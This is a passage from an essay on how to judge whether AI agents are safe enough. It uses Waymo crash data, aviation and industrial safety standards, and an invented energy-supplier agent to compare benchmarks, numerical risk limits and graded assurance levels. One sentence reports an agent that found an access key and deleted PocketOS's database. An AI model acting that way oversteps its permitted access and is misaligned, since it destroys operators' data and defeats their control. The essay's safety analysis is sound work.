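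Waymo did this analysis itself. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, did an independent one, announced in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers read accounts of individual incidents and kept those that a person would typically report to the police. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own result. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the cars often travel empty, which lowers the injury rate because fewer people are inside to get hurt.

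Waymo's estimated safety gain in San Francisco depends heavily on the measure. IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes there, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the lower figure may partly reflect inconsistency in which crashes count as reportable. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was slightly higher than that of human drivers, although the sample was small. The evidence that the fleet is safer is strong, but an operator who could choose the city and the measure after seeing the results could make the gain look very large or quite modest. Anyone who applies this criterion to an agent should fix the measure in advance.

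### The argument for comparing

Nobody has agreed how many wrongful disconnections a year are acceptable from a customer-service agent, but a company can apply a comparative rule without that number. It needs only the record of its existing service. Customers have tolerated that service for years, and a regulator who never objected to 150 errors a year from the staff would need a good reason to forbid an agent that makes 100.

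Comparing an agent with what it replaces also brings in the harm caused by waiting. Waymo estimated that its cars, driving over 4 million miles a week, were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. If that is right, keeping a fleet of that size off the road for another month of testing would lead to three or four such crashes. A regulator who looked only at the new system's risk would miss them, because human drivers would cause them. Jonathan Adkins complains in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, a statement from GHSA, the association of American state road-safety offices, that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the human record. For the energy supplier, a year's delay means 50 more errors, costing £15,000 if the staff's mistakes cost as much as the agent's.

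The existing level of risk may be a poor standard. Streetsblog USA called the bar set by human drivers "way too low" in its headline on the IIHS study. STRMTG's factor of 0.2 makes the standard stricter while still basing it on existing risk, but someone then has to justify the factor, and the rule becomes less simple.

### The example agent against the staff

The agent passes on total errors because it makes 100 a year and the staff make 150. It fails on cut-offs of dependent customers because it causes 0.5 a year and the staff cause 0.3.

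By BMW's measure, whether the agent or the staff are safer depends on which failures the company counts. Measured in conversations instead of kilometres, the agent averages 10,000 between errors and the staff about 6,700. But the agent cuts off a dependent customer once every 2 million conversations, while the staff do so once every 3.3 million or so.

The company could combine the two results by putting a price on each death, as in the ALARP calculation. The agent saves £15,000 a year through fewer errors, and its additional 0.002 expected deaths count as £4,000 at £2 million each. The calculation would favour the agent as long as preventing a death was valued at less than £7.5 million. The BMW framework excludes pricing deaths in this way, and there is good reason to be wary of it here because the people who benefit from the savings are not the ones who bear the added risk of death.

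Under GAME, the £15,000 would not count, because STRMTG's demonstration covers only people's safety. If the refrigeration on a driverless lorry fails and the cargo spoils, STRMTG does not treat that as an accident. By the same reasoning, a mistaken refund would not be an accident either. The hazard to dependent customers would have grown by two thirds, with no gain in anyone's safety to offset it.

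The company might solve the problem with an operating measure, such as sending every conversation with a dependent customer to its remaining staff. If these customers, who are 1% of the total, get in touch as often as everyone else and are no more likely to run into an error, the company will make about 100.5 errors a year, and cut-offs will stay at 0.3. The service would then be at least as safe as before on both counts. This depends on the company knowing who is dependent, and somebody who came home from hospital last week with an oxygen machine may not be on its list.

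With the French factor of 0.2, the limits would be 30 errors and 0.06 cut-offs a year. The agent would exceed both, whether alone or combined with staff. STRMTG chose that factor for road traffic, and a regulator of energy suppliers would have to choose its own.

The company could confirm the difference in total errors within about a year. But even if the agent and the staff worked side by side at their present rates, the expected gap in cut-offs would take about 80 years to reach two standard errors. The company would have to judge the risk of cut-offs by tests and analysis, much as BMW does with crashes before launch.

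Differences in record-keeping may also bias the comparison. Companies that run automated cars have to report even minor contacts, while many human crashes go unreported, which is why Waymo corrects its benchmark. Similarly, an agent's actions all leave a log, but a clerk's wrong cancellation may go unnoticed. If the staff made 200 errors a year and the company knew of only 150, the agent would look worse relative to the staff than it is. For a fair comparison, the company should check a sample of old conversations by the same method it uses for the agent.

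### Koopman's objections

Phil Koopman does not think a positive risk balance is enough to make automated cars acceptable, partly because a fleet can reduce total harm while moving risk onto vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians. The example agent does the same to dependent customers. Defenders of the rule can reply that operators should make the comparison separately for each group. Waymo already does this to some extent, and reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists. This approach works for large groups but runs into the problem of the 80 years for small ones. Somebody also has to decide which groups deserve a separate comparison, and whether the resulting distribution of risk is fair remains a separate question.

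Koopman also objects that a good average does not excuse breaking the rules. The police can fine a driver for running a red light however few accidents that driver has had. A company could not defend an agent that reads out one customer's account details to another by showing that clerks used to do it more often. GAME meets this objection better than a positive risk balance does, because operators must follow the applicable regulations before they compare anything. An energy supplier could likewise check an agent against data protection and consumer law first, then compare it with staff only on what the law leaves open.

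His third objection is that vehicle regulators act on specific defects, even in cars with a good overall record. Waymo recalled its own software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The comparison with human drivers can justify putting the fleet on the road, but the operator still has to correct defects as it finds them. STRMTG takes this view of danger spots. Suppose that 20 of the agent's 100 yearly errors come from one common phrase, which it misreads as a request to cancel a visit. The company could hardly justify leaving that fault in place because the staff used to make 150 errors. A comparison of yearly totals also doesn't account for an outage that stops every copy of the agent at once, since clerks seldom all stop work together.

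Each reply adds a requirement to the comparison, such as separate results for vulnerable groups, compliance with the law, or a duty to fix known defects. Koopman is therefore right that a better average is not enough by itself. A better average may still be necessary, because if an agent does more harm than the staff it replaces, a company would need some other large benefit to justify using the agent.

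### What an agent should be compared with

The staff are the reference in this example because the agent took over their work. They would not qualify as a reference system under GAME, since a clerk and an agent are different types of system. The company could still derive a numerical target from the staff's error rate, as French operators do from the accident record of human drivers. The company would then need to add a margin because the agent is new.

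Clerks with better software would set a more demanding standard. The BMW researchers faced a similar choice of baseline with automatic emergency braking. Many human drivers already benefit from it, so a fair baseline has to include it. Suppose a warning on the clerk's screen would reduce cut-offs of dependent customers from 0.3 to 0.1 a year (another invented figure). The agent's rate of 0.5 would then be five times the clerks' rate. If the company compares the agent only with clerks on an old system, it benefits from having neglected that system. The better comparison is with the service it could reasonably provide if it kept the staff, although that service is hypothetical and its error rate is an estimate.

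After a few years the natural reference will be an older agent, which is the same type of system and has complete logs. Many agents would fail STRMTG's requirement of two years in service, because suppliers often replace the underlying model sooner. Repeated comparisons can also let risk rise gradually. If the company's tests are too small to detect a 10% increase in errors, and each of five successive versions is 10% worse than the one before, the fifth will make 161 errors a year, more than the staff made, even though every version passed. The company can prevent this by keeping the original figure of 150 as an upper limit.

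An agent may do a task that nobody did before, such as reviewing the payment plans of all 400,000 customers overnight. Compared with doing nothing, every wrong change adds harm, so the agent can pass the test only if the company also counts the harm that the reviews prevent. The French fallback is more useful here. The company could look for existing rules that fit particular hazards, such as its limits on refunds by junior staff, and analyse the remaining hazards directly.

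Developers of the most capable AI models face a similar choice when they assess "marginal risk", the danger that a new model adds to what people could already do without it. By 2026, critics were pointing out that developers used inconsistent baselines. A developer can compare its model with a world without AI, an internet search, or models its competitors have already released. The same model may look dangerous when compared with a world without AI but harmless when compared with competitors' models. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

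If each developer measures its agent against its competitors' latest models, small increases in risk from each release can add up to a large one. The error rate creeps up as it did with the successive agents, but across several companies. STRMTG guards against this by refusing to accept equivalence with an unsatisfactory system and by having an independent assessor check the operator's choice of reference. A company that compares its agent with a competitor's would need both safeguards, because the competitor's agent may never have passed any test.

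## The case for a fixed numerical limit on failure

Successive agents can get steadily worse even if each one passes a comparison with the one before it. A fixed limit prevents this because it doesn't depend on how other systems perform. A regulator or company sets the highest failure rate it will accept, and no system may exceed it. The best-known limit of this kind comes from aviation, where a catastrophic failure may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

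### Where one in a billion comes from

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on showing that an airliner's systems are safe, gives the history of the figure. In the 1960s, Britain's aviation authority had to decide how reliable the systems of Concorde, the supersonic airliner, needed to be. It estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and that roughly 10% of them resulted from the design of aircraft systems. It reasoned that system failures should therefore cause less than one severe accident per 10 million hours.

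To check that total, engineers would have had to add up the probabilities of every dangerous failure in the aircraft, which the authority considered impractical. It assumed instead that an aircraft has no more than 100 "failure conditions" that could be catastrophic, and gave each of them an equal share:

(1 ÷ 1,000,000) × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 ÷ 1,000,000,000

The limit of one in a billion applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, and the limit for all of them together is one in 10 million. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the Concorde figures because it considers airliners' safety record acceptable.

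Two of the three inputs were rough estimates, and the third was an assumption that made the work manageable. The calculation also started from the accident record of existing aircraft, much as the French target for driverless shuttles starts from the record of ordinary traffic, so aviation's limit was originally a comparison. It became fixed because regulators didn't change it.

The last step would be hard to repeat for an agent. Engineers can go through an aircraft's functions one by one and ask what happens if each fails. An agent can combine its tools in ways that depend on what customers type, and nobody has a complete list of the dangerous combinations. If there were 1,000 of them instead of 100, and each exactly met its limit, the total risk would be ten times as high as intended.

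### The full scale

Catastrophic failures are the top of a scale on which the permitted probability falls as the effects get worse.

| Class of failure | Effect on passengers and others | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Physical discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
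| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The average covers the whole operating life of every aircraft of the type. Suppose 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in all. A failure condition that just meets the catastrophic limit would then have about a 9% chance of ever occurring in the fleet. This fits the FAA's description of such a failure as one not expected during the total life of all aircraft of the type.

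The FAA may accept a calculated rate up to three times the limit for the two most serious classes, because data on how often components fail are imprecise. But a calculated rate within the limit is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The FAA intends the numbers to supplement engineering judgement and says they are not goals for the accident rate.

A separate rule requires that no single failure be catastrophic. Engineers must assume that any one component will fail during a flight and show that the aircraft survives, even if they calculate that the component fails only once in 10 billion hours. The rule also treats several failures as one if engineers cannot show that they are independent, for example because two units share a power supply.

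This rule may be more useful for agents than the numerical limit, because a company can check it against the design without knowing any failure rate. In the invented example, one misread sentence is enough to cancel an engineer's visit to a dependent customer. The aviation rule concerns failures that kill at least two people, so strictly it would not apply here. A company that applied the same principle to single deaths would need a safeguard between the misreading and the cancellation. A conventional program that blocks cancellations for listed customers would be a better choice than a second copy of the same model, which would not qualify because it might well misread the same sentence.

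A human reviewer might also qualify as a safeguard, but the company could not simply assign the reviewer an error rate. The FAA does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to flight crews' mistakes. Manufacturers may count on a pilot's action only if the pilot will recognise the problem and can reasonably deal with it in time without an excessive workload. By that standard, a clerk who approves hundreds of agent actions an hour would be a weak safeguard.

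### Why AI systems might need such a limit

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which most agents run, should meet established risk thresholds when they become part of defence or safety-critical systems. It cites as precedent Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the numerical analysis of risk. Starr proposed that the risk of death from nuclear power should not exceed about 1 in 10,000 per person per year, which he equated with the risks people accept in everyday life. HSE later used the same figure as its upper limit for the public.

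Khlaaf and Myers West are mainly concerned with who sets the limit. In Starr's view, engineers in a democracy should estimate how large a risk is, and elected representatives and regulators should decide how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West say that governments have not made this decision for AI, so AI companies, which profit from deployment, are making it instead. They also reject average human performance as the threshold, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do.

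This is a strong argument for having someone other than the developer set the limit, but it helps less in choosing a limit for an energy supplier. Aviation's figures refer to flight hours and crashes, and most customer-service agents are not safety-critical in Khlaaf and Myers West's sense. HSE's figures for individual risk are easier to apply because they cover a person's yearly chance of death, whatever the cause.

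Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, proposed a more cautious use of numbers. A company or regulator would first set a limit on risk, for instance that a model must not raise the chance of a certain cyberattack by more than a given amount. Analysts would then work out which model abilities, combined with which safeguards, would keep the risk below that limit. Those abilities would become the capability thresholds that the company tests for. Setting this limit in advance would discourage companies from deciding what is acceptable after seeing the results, and would help them spend their safety budgets consistently. Koessler and colleagues wanted the limit to inform decisions but not determine them, because estimates of AI risk were so unreliable.

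The energy supplier could use the same method. Suppose it takes HSE's "broadly acceptable" level of 1 in a million a year as its limit for each dependent customer. For 4,000 customers, that allows 0.004 deaths a year. If 1% of cut-offs are fatal, it allows 0.4 cut-offs a year, and if 1 in 200 wrong actions causes a cut-off, it allows 80 wrong actions. The agent makes 100, so it would need to make a fifth fewer. The company can check the number of wrong actions against this limit within a year, whereas deaths would be too rare to check that quickly. But the limit of 80 depends on two uncertain rates. If 5% of cut-offs were fatal, the company could allow only 16 wrong actions a year.

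### What developers have published so far

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, scored the safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. No developer stated the risk it would tolerate as a combination of probability and severity.

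Some AI developers had defined severe harm. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI used a threshold of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. Neither gave the probability of such an event that it would accept, as aviation standards do for catastrophic failures.

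The scores cover only published commitments, so a company may have stricter limits internally. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational, and in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the framework they had assessed. Their finding that no company had published a full risk limit matters more than the exact scores, which depend on how they weighted the criteria.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to supply a common unit in July 2026. For each way of misusing a model, they calculate the expected yearly harm:

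E = N × P × h

The expected yearly harm from one kind of misuse is N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm done by each success. The risk that a model adds is the difference between this figure with AI and without it, summed over all kinds of misuse. One estimate is that public access to a model with the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add about $68 billion of cybercrime damage a year. The benchmark was $1 billion, taken from Californian law, although the law applies that figure to a single incident.

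Most of the inputs were the researchers' own assumptions. The estimate also scales with the total cost of cybercrime. They put this at $500 billion a year, but it could be from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and that range alone would move the result from about $14 billion to $136 billion. Both figures are far above $1 billion, so a very rough estimate can sometimes be enough to decide the question, if the other assumptions are not badly wrong.

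For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose a defensible number. Even for cyberattacks, their proposed trigger for extra safeguards is a capability test that does not depend on the dollar estimate. A model meets it if it can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network at a rate distinguishable from zero. Their work therefore gives more support to using a risk limit to choose what to test, as Koessler and colleagues suggested, than to approving a model because its expected harm is below a set figure.

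### Estimating risk without a failure record

When there is no record of past disasters, engineers often use probabilistic risk assessment. They trace the sequences of events that could lead to an accident, such as damage to a reactor core, and estimate the probability of each step. For a power grid, they can combine the known failure rates of generators, transformers and circuit breakers based on how these are connected.

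*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) explains why this doesn't carry over directly. Nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and the network can change whenever its developer retrains it. Some harm also comes from a system succeeding at something nobody wanted. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database found an access key and used it effectively, which a list of faulty components would not have included.

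The adapted method starts from the system's abilities, knowledge and means of acting on the world, and the areas of life it could affect. Assessors trace how these could lead to harms, then estimate the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. They also record the evidence and assumptions behind each judgement.

Giving a band is more honest than giving an exact figure, but a band is precise enough for only some decisions. If assessors estimate that the example agent causes between 1 and 10 deaths per billion conversations, they can tell that it meets a limit of 100 per billion, but not whether it meets a limit of 5.

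Some risk scores for agents cannot be compared with a limit. Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, multiply factors such as the frequency of a threat and the severity of its outcome, then divide by the effectiveness of the controls. A simulated warehouse robot scored 2,563,283. They warn that such scores are useful only for comparison with each other, because the scale does not correspond to money or physical damage. A company could use the score to choose between two designs, but not to decide whether either is safe enough.

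### Failures per what?

A limit on failure needs a unit of exposure. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, suggest miles, hours spent on tasks or calls to software tools, depending on the system. They also point out that we can't calculate a failure rate from a count of incidents unless we know how much the system was used. We can't tell from the PocketOS deletion, for example, how often coding sessions end that way.

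For the example agent, suppose that a conversation lasts six minutes, another invented figure. The million conversations a year then take 100,000 hours.

| Invented figures | Per year | Per conversation | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Cut-offs of dependent customers | 0.5 | 5 in 10 million | 5 in a million |
| Deaths | 0.005 | 5 in a billion | 5 in 100 million |

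Aviation's limit of one in a billion covers failures that kill several people at once, and it applies to the failure itself, which here is the cut-off. It is therefore unsound to compare that limit with the agent's death rate, which is 5 times as high per conversation and 50 times as high per hour. The agent's rate of 5 cut-offs per million hours is within the limit of 10 if the company classes a cut-off as "major", because the customer suffers distress and perhaps injury, but it is 50 times over the limit if the company classes a cut-off as "hazardous", because the customer may die. "Hazardous" seems right when 1 in 100 cases is fatal, but somebody has to choose the class before the rate can be checked against a limit.

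Hourly rates make faster software look more dangerous. If the agent handled the same conversations in three minutes instead of six, its hourly death rate would double, although no more customers would die. A company could also lower the rate by making the agent slower. Counting deaths per conversation avoids this problem, but a company could then halve the rate by splitting each conversation into two.

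An average can also understate the risk in the dangerous cases. If a failure matters only during landing, the FAA does not let manufacturers average its probability over the whole flight. Likewise, the energy supplier should not average the risk of cut-offs over conversations with customers who cannot suffer one. If dependent customers contact the supplier as often as everyone else, they account for 10,000 conversations a year, and the agent cuts off one dependent customer in every 20,000 of these conversations. The best unit for this agent is probably the yearly risk to each dependent customer, which is 1.25 in a million, because the company cannot lower that figure by changing how it counts conversations.

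### Long tasks and what the tests measure

Agents also work in steps, and small failure rates add up. If a task has 50 steps, each step succeeds 99.9% of the time and the failures are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is

0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

If a task takes 50 steps and each step has a one in 1,000 chance of causing the task to fail, about one task in 20 would fail. To bring that down to one in 10,000, each step could fail only about twice in a million attempts. This calculation is too pessimistic if the agent corrects some of its mistakes, and it can be wrong in either direction if one step affects the next. Anterola and colleagues account for the effect of one step on another by using the probability that each step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. To estimate those probabilities, a tester would need to observe whole tasks rather than test each step alone.

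Rabanser and colleagues, whose study of 15 models has already supplied evidence on consistency, tested agents on whole tasks. Besides simulated airline customer service, they used GAIA, a collection of 165 assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. They defined 12 metrics in four groups:

- consistency, whether repeated runs give the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar resources
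- robustness, whether performance holds up when tools fail, data formats change or somebody rewords the request
- predictability, whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results
- safety, how often the agent breaks the rules and how serious the violations are.

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only a little. The gains were moderate in customer service and very small on GAIA. Most models coped well when the researchers made tools fail at random 20% of the time, so their sensitivity to wording is more surprising. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were no better at recognising which answers were wrong. Agents need this ability to decide which cases to hand to a person. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach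 the same task.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score because an average could hide rare but severe failures. They calculate a separate safety score by multiplying the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtracting the result from 1. A minor violation counts as 0.25 and a severe one as 1. An agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation in 4%. Under aviation's scale the two would not be equal, because each class of severity has its own limit.

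The study's results cover agents under ordinary conditions and accidental faults, but not deliberate attacks. Its scores, which run from 0 to 1, are not failure rates in service. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies could require minimum scores before an agent leaves its trial phase, with stricter requirements if it acts without human approval. That would be a kind of numerical limit, though much coarser than aviation's.

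Testing alone cannot confirm very low failure rates before deployment. Anterola and colleagues note that two successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. To be 95% confident that the example agent cuts off dependent customers in no more than 5 in 10 million conversations, the company would need about six million conversations without a single such failure, or six years of normal use. It would probably have replaced the model by then, and Pan and colleagues warn that evidence from one version may not apply to the next. Aircraft manufacturers face the same problem, since a billion hours of testing would take 114,000 years. They calculate the failure rate from component data instead, and for mistakes in complex software they rely on disciplined development rather than a failure probability.

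### Does a number give false precision?

A figure such as 5 deaths per billion conversations looks more exact than the guesses it is based on. If 5% of cut-offs were fatal instead of 1%, the figure would be 25. A company that wants to deploy an agent also has a reason to choose the lower guess, and Koessler and colleagues list this incentive among the arguments against risk thresholds.

Supporters of numerical limits reply that a company has a risk threshold even if it never states one. Koessler and colleagues point out that a company necessarily accepts some level of risk when it releases a system. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company that hasn't said how much risk it accepts has set its tolerance implicitly through its choice of safeguards, and outsiders will find that tolerance hard to examine. The energy supplier accepts about 0.005 deaths a year when it switches the agent on,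 whether or not anyone has done the calculation.

The reply justifies stating a limit, but it doesn't improve the estimate. A regulator can set a limit of 1 in a million a year for each dependent customer even if the company knows only that the true risk is between 0.3 and 6 in a million. With that range, the company cannot claim to meet the limit. The FAA expects manufacturers to add a margin of safety when they cannot validate an important assumption. For the energy supplier, that could mean removing the agent's power to cancel dependent customers' visits, which would reduce the risk even if the company never learned the exact rate.

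## The case for grading how rigorously a system is built

An aircraft manufacturer shows that its engineers built and checked the flight software as carefully as the worst effect of a fault warrants, instead of calculating a failure rate for it. This approach is attractive for AI agents because their failure rates are hard to establish.

### Random and systematic failures

Pumps fail because they wear out. Identical pumps wear out at different times, so a manufacturer that has run thousands of them can estimate how many will fail in a year. Engineers call these failures random. Software doesn't wear out. Its failures are systematic, meaning they come from faults in the design. A design fault is present in every copy from the first day and causes a failure whenever the conditions that trigger it recur. A fresh copy has the same fault, so somebody has to change the design to fix it.

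Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives the example of two parts of a program that wrongly use the same variable at the same time. The resulting failure can look random because it depends on timing, but its cause is a design mistake. Khlaaf argues that measuring software by random failure rates is technically infeasible and wouldn't uncover such mistakes.

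A systematic fault can still cause failures at some rate. If the energy supplier's agent misreads a certain phrase as a request to cancel a visit, it will fail as often as customers use that phrase. But this rate depends on the customers as well as the software, and it could jump if the company used the phrase in a letter to all of them.

Agents blur the distinction between random and systematic failures a little, since the same request can succeed on one run and fail on the next. But their failures are still systematic in the relevant sense, because every copy of the agent is prone to them and replacing a part will not fix them.

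### Aviation's five levels

Developers of airborne software follow DO-178C, an American standard that the European body EUROCAE publishes as ED-12C. The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, accepts the standard as a way to show compliance. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, the manufacturer should satisfy every objective for the software's assigned level.

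Design assurance levels (DALs) run from A to E. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* explains that the level depends on how a software failure could affect the whole system, which the manufacturer determines beforehand in a safety assessment. The assessment has to cover more than software that stops working, since failure also includes malfunction and unintended function, according to *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*. If the energy supplier's agent goes offline, customers have to wait, but somebody could die if it cancels a visit without being asked.

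| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check | What tests of the code must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition, shown to affect the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

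An objective is something the developer has to show, for example that the code complies with its requirements. Independence means someone other than the author does the checking. Level A has only nine more objectives than level C, but it requires an independent check for six times as many objectives.

The tests also become more thorough. Suppose a program has one rule, which blocks an action if the customer is on the list of dependent customers and the action is a cancellation. At level C, the tests must run the line that blocks the action. At level B, they must also include a case in which the program lets an action through. At level A, they must show that both conditions matter, so the tester tries a cancellation for a listed customer, which the program should block, and then a cancellation for an unlisted customer and a booking for a listed customer, which it should allow.

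Rapita Systems' table gives a failure rate for each level. The level A rate, less than one failure in a billion hours, is the limit for the aircraft function that the software supports. DO-178C assigns no failure probability to software, and meeting all 71 objectives doesn't establish one.

### Safety integrity levels

Many industries, including chemicals and machinery, use IEC 61508, a general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. In the standard, a "safety function" brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazardous event threatens. One example is closing a valve to shut off the supply when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Each function has one of four grades, called safety integrity levels (SILs), with 4 the most demanding.

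| Level | Function needed no more than once a year: chance that it fails when needed | Function needed more often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

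There are two scales because some safety systems rarely have to act and others act all the time. A shutdown valve may have to close only once in ten years, so what matters is whether it works when needed. A system that continuously controls a train's brakes can cause an accident as soon as it fails dangerously, so engineers count its dangerous failures per hour.

To allocate a level, engineers estimate how often the hazardous event would happen without the function and decide how often they can tolerate it. The ratio of the two is the required risk reduction. The standard also offers qualitative methods for when the numbers are too uncertain.

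For hardware, engineers can check the result against component failure rates. For software, the level determines which development techniques the standard recommends, and developers have to justify leaving out any that it highly recommends. Khlaaf describes this as applying increasingly rigorous techniques to reduce the probability of failure. The standard uses a probability of failure to choose the techniques, but applying them all does not measure that probability.

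### A level for the example agent's guard

Suppose all of the invented agent's 0.5 cut-offs a year happen because it wrongly cancels an engineer's visit. The company decides to tolerate one cut-off in 500 years, or 0.002 a year (also an invented figure). The company puts a small program between the agent and the booking system. The program refuses all cancellations for anyone on the list of dependent customers, who must phone a clerk instead.

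required risk reduction = 0.5 ÷ 0.002 = 250

highest tolerable chance of failure when needed = 1 ÷ 250 = 0.004

The agent wrongly tries to cancel a dependent customer's visit less than once a year, so the first scale applies. A chance of 0.004 is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, so the program is a level 2 safety function.

A program this simple can reach this level. About 750 realistic test cancellations without a failure would give 95% confidence that the program fails no more than 4 times in 1,000. Showing a comparable result for the agent itself would take millions of conversations. The company could also test one cancellation for each of the 4,000 customers on the list. Once the program is in service, dependent customers who really want to cancel will also encounter it, so the company should notice fairly soon if it stops working.

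The list is a bigger problem than the code. If 16 of the 4,000 dependent customers are missing from it, the program will miss about 0.4% of the dangerous cancellations. That uses up the whole allowance of 0.004, even if the code is perfect. A company that applied every level 2 programming technique but took its list from an outdated spreadsheet would not have a level 2 function.

The level also depends on the target. The limit of 0.4 cut-offs a year, based on HSE's "broadly acceptable" risk, requires a reduction by a factor of only 1.25, and the limit of 0.06, based on the French rule for driverless shuttles, requires a factor of about 8. Both are too small for level 1, which starts at a factor of 10. The much stricter target of 0.002 is easiest to defend on ALARP grounds, since the program costs little. Graded rigour doesn't define how much risk is acceptable, so a company has to take that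 figure from one of the other criteria.

### Why the scheme suits agents

A graded scheme requires more rigorous work on a system when its failure could do more harm. A company might use the same language model in one agent that answers questions about tariffs and another that cancels heating visits. The tariff agent may need little more than ordinary testing, but a wrong cancellation can kill, which would probably count as "hazardous" in aviation and call for level B. The scheme also gives companies a reason to limit what their agents can do. If the company removes the cancellation tool, the worst possible effect is less severe, and the company needs less evidence that the agent is safe.

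The more important advantage is that the company doesn't need to know the agent's failure rate. An aviation level depends only on the worst effect a failure could have, so the company can set it before the agent has handled any conversations.

The level 2 calculation used the agent's rate of 0.5 cut-offs a year, but the company can avoid relying on that figure by assuming the worst case, in which the agent is constantly trying to cancel dependent customers' visits. Every dangerous failure of the blocking program then leads to a cut-off, so the program may fail dangerously no more than 0.002 times a year. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives about 2.3 failures per 10 million hours, which is again level 2 on the second scale. This calculation counts each failure as one cut-off, but a program that stayed broken for a week could allow many, so the booking system should refuse all cancellations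 whenever the program isn't running.

In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) also call for a framework similar to the graded certification schemes of aviation and the car industry. It would be shared across power systems, autonomous vehicles and robots, high-performance computing, and communication networks. They surveyed the use of agents in these four fields and found the same gaps in each under different names, including a lack of safety guarantees when conditions change and too little human oversight. They outline a path towards the framework, but do not yet provide one that a company could use for certification.

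### Khlaaf's objection

Engineers who write a conventional program decide what it will do in each situation, so a reviewer can compare the code with the requirements and trace a fault to the lines that caused it. The techniques in DO-178C and IEC 61508 rely on this connection between design and behaviour. Khlaaf argues that the connection does not hold for machine learning, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. A language model built with every prescribed technique might still misread "I won't need the engineer to call before he comes" as a request to cancel the visit.

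Khlaaf adds that many techniques for building confidence in software don't transfer to learned models, and that equivalents are missing or unfinished. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). An annex supports Khlaaf's point by reviewing the software techniques in IEC 61508 one by one. Many carry over, such as fault detection and testing against expected results. Coding standards work for the software libraries that run a model but are very difficult to apply to the model itself. Formal proof is possible only for parts of an AI application.

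Even writing the requirements can be hard. In the annex's example, a system must detect every pedestrian, but it is difficult to define all the cases, such as a person in a wheelchair. It is also difficult to define all the cases covered by "Never leave a dependent customer without heat".

Code coverage tests also lose most of their meaning for language models. A language model runs largely the same code for every conversation, and the differences in its behaviour come from billions of learned numbers. A tester could therefore run nearly every line of code with a few conversations and still learn almost nothing about how the model will respond to the next customer.

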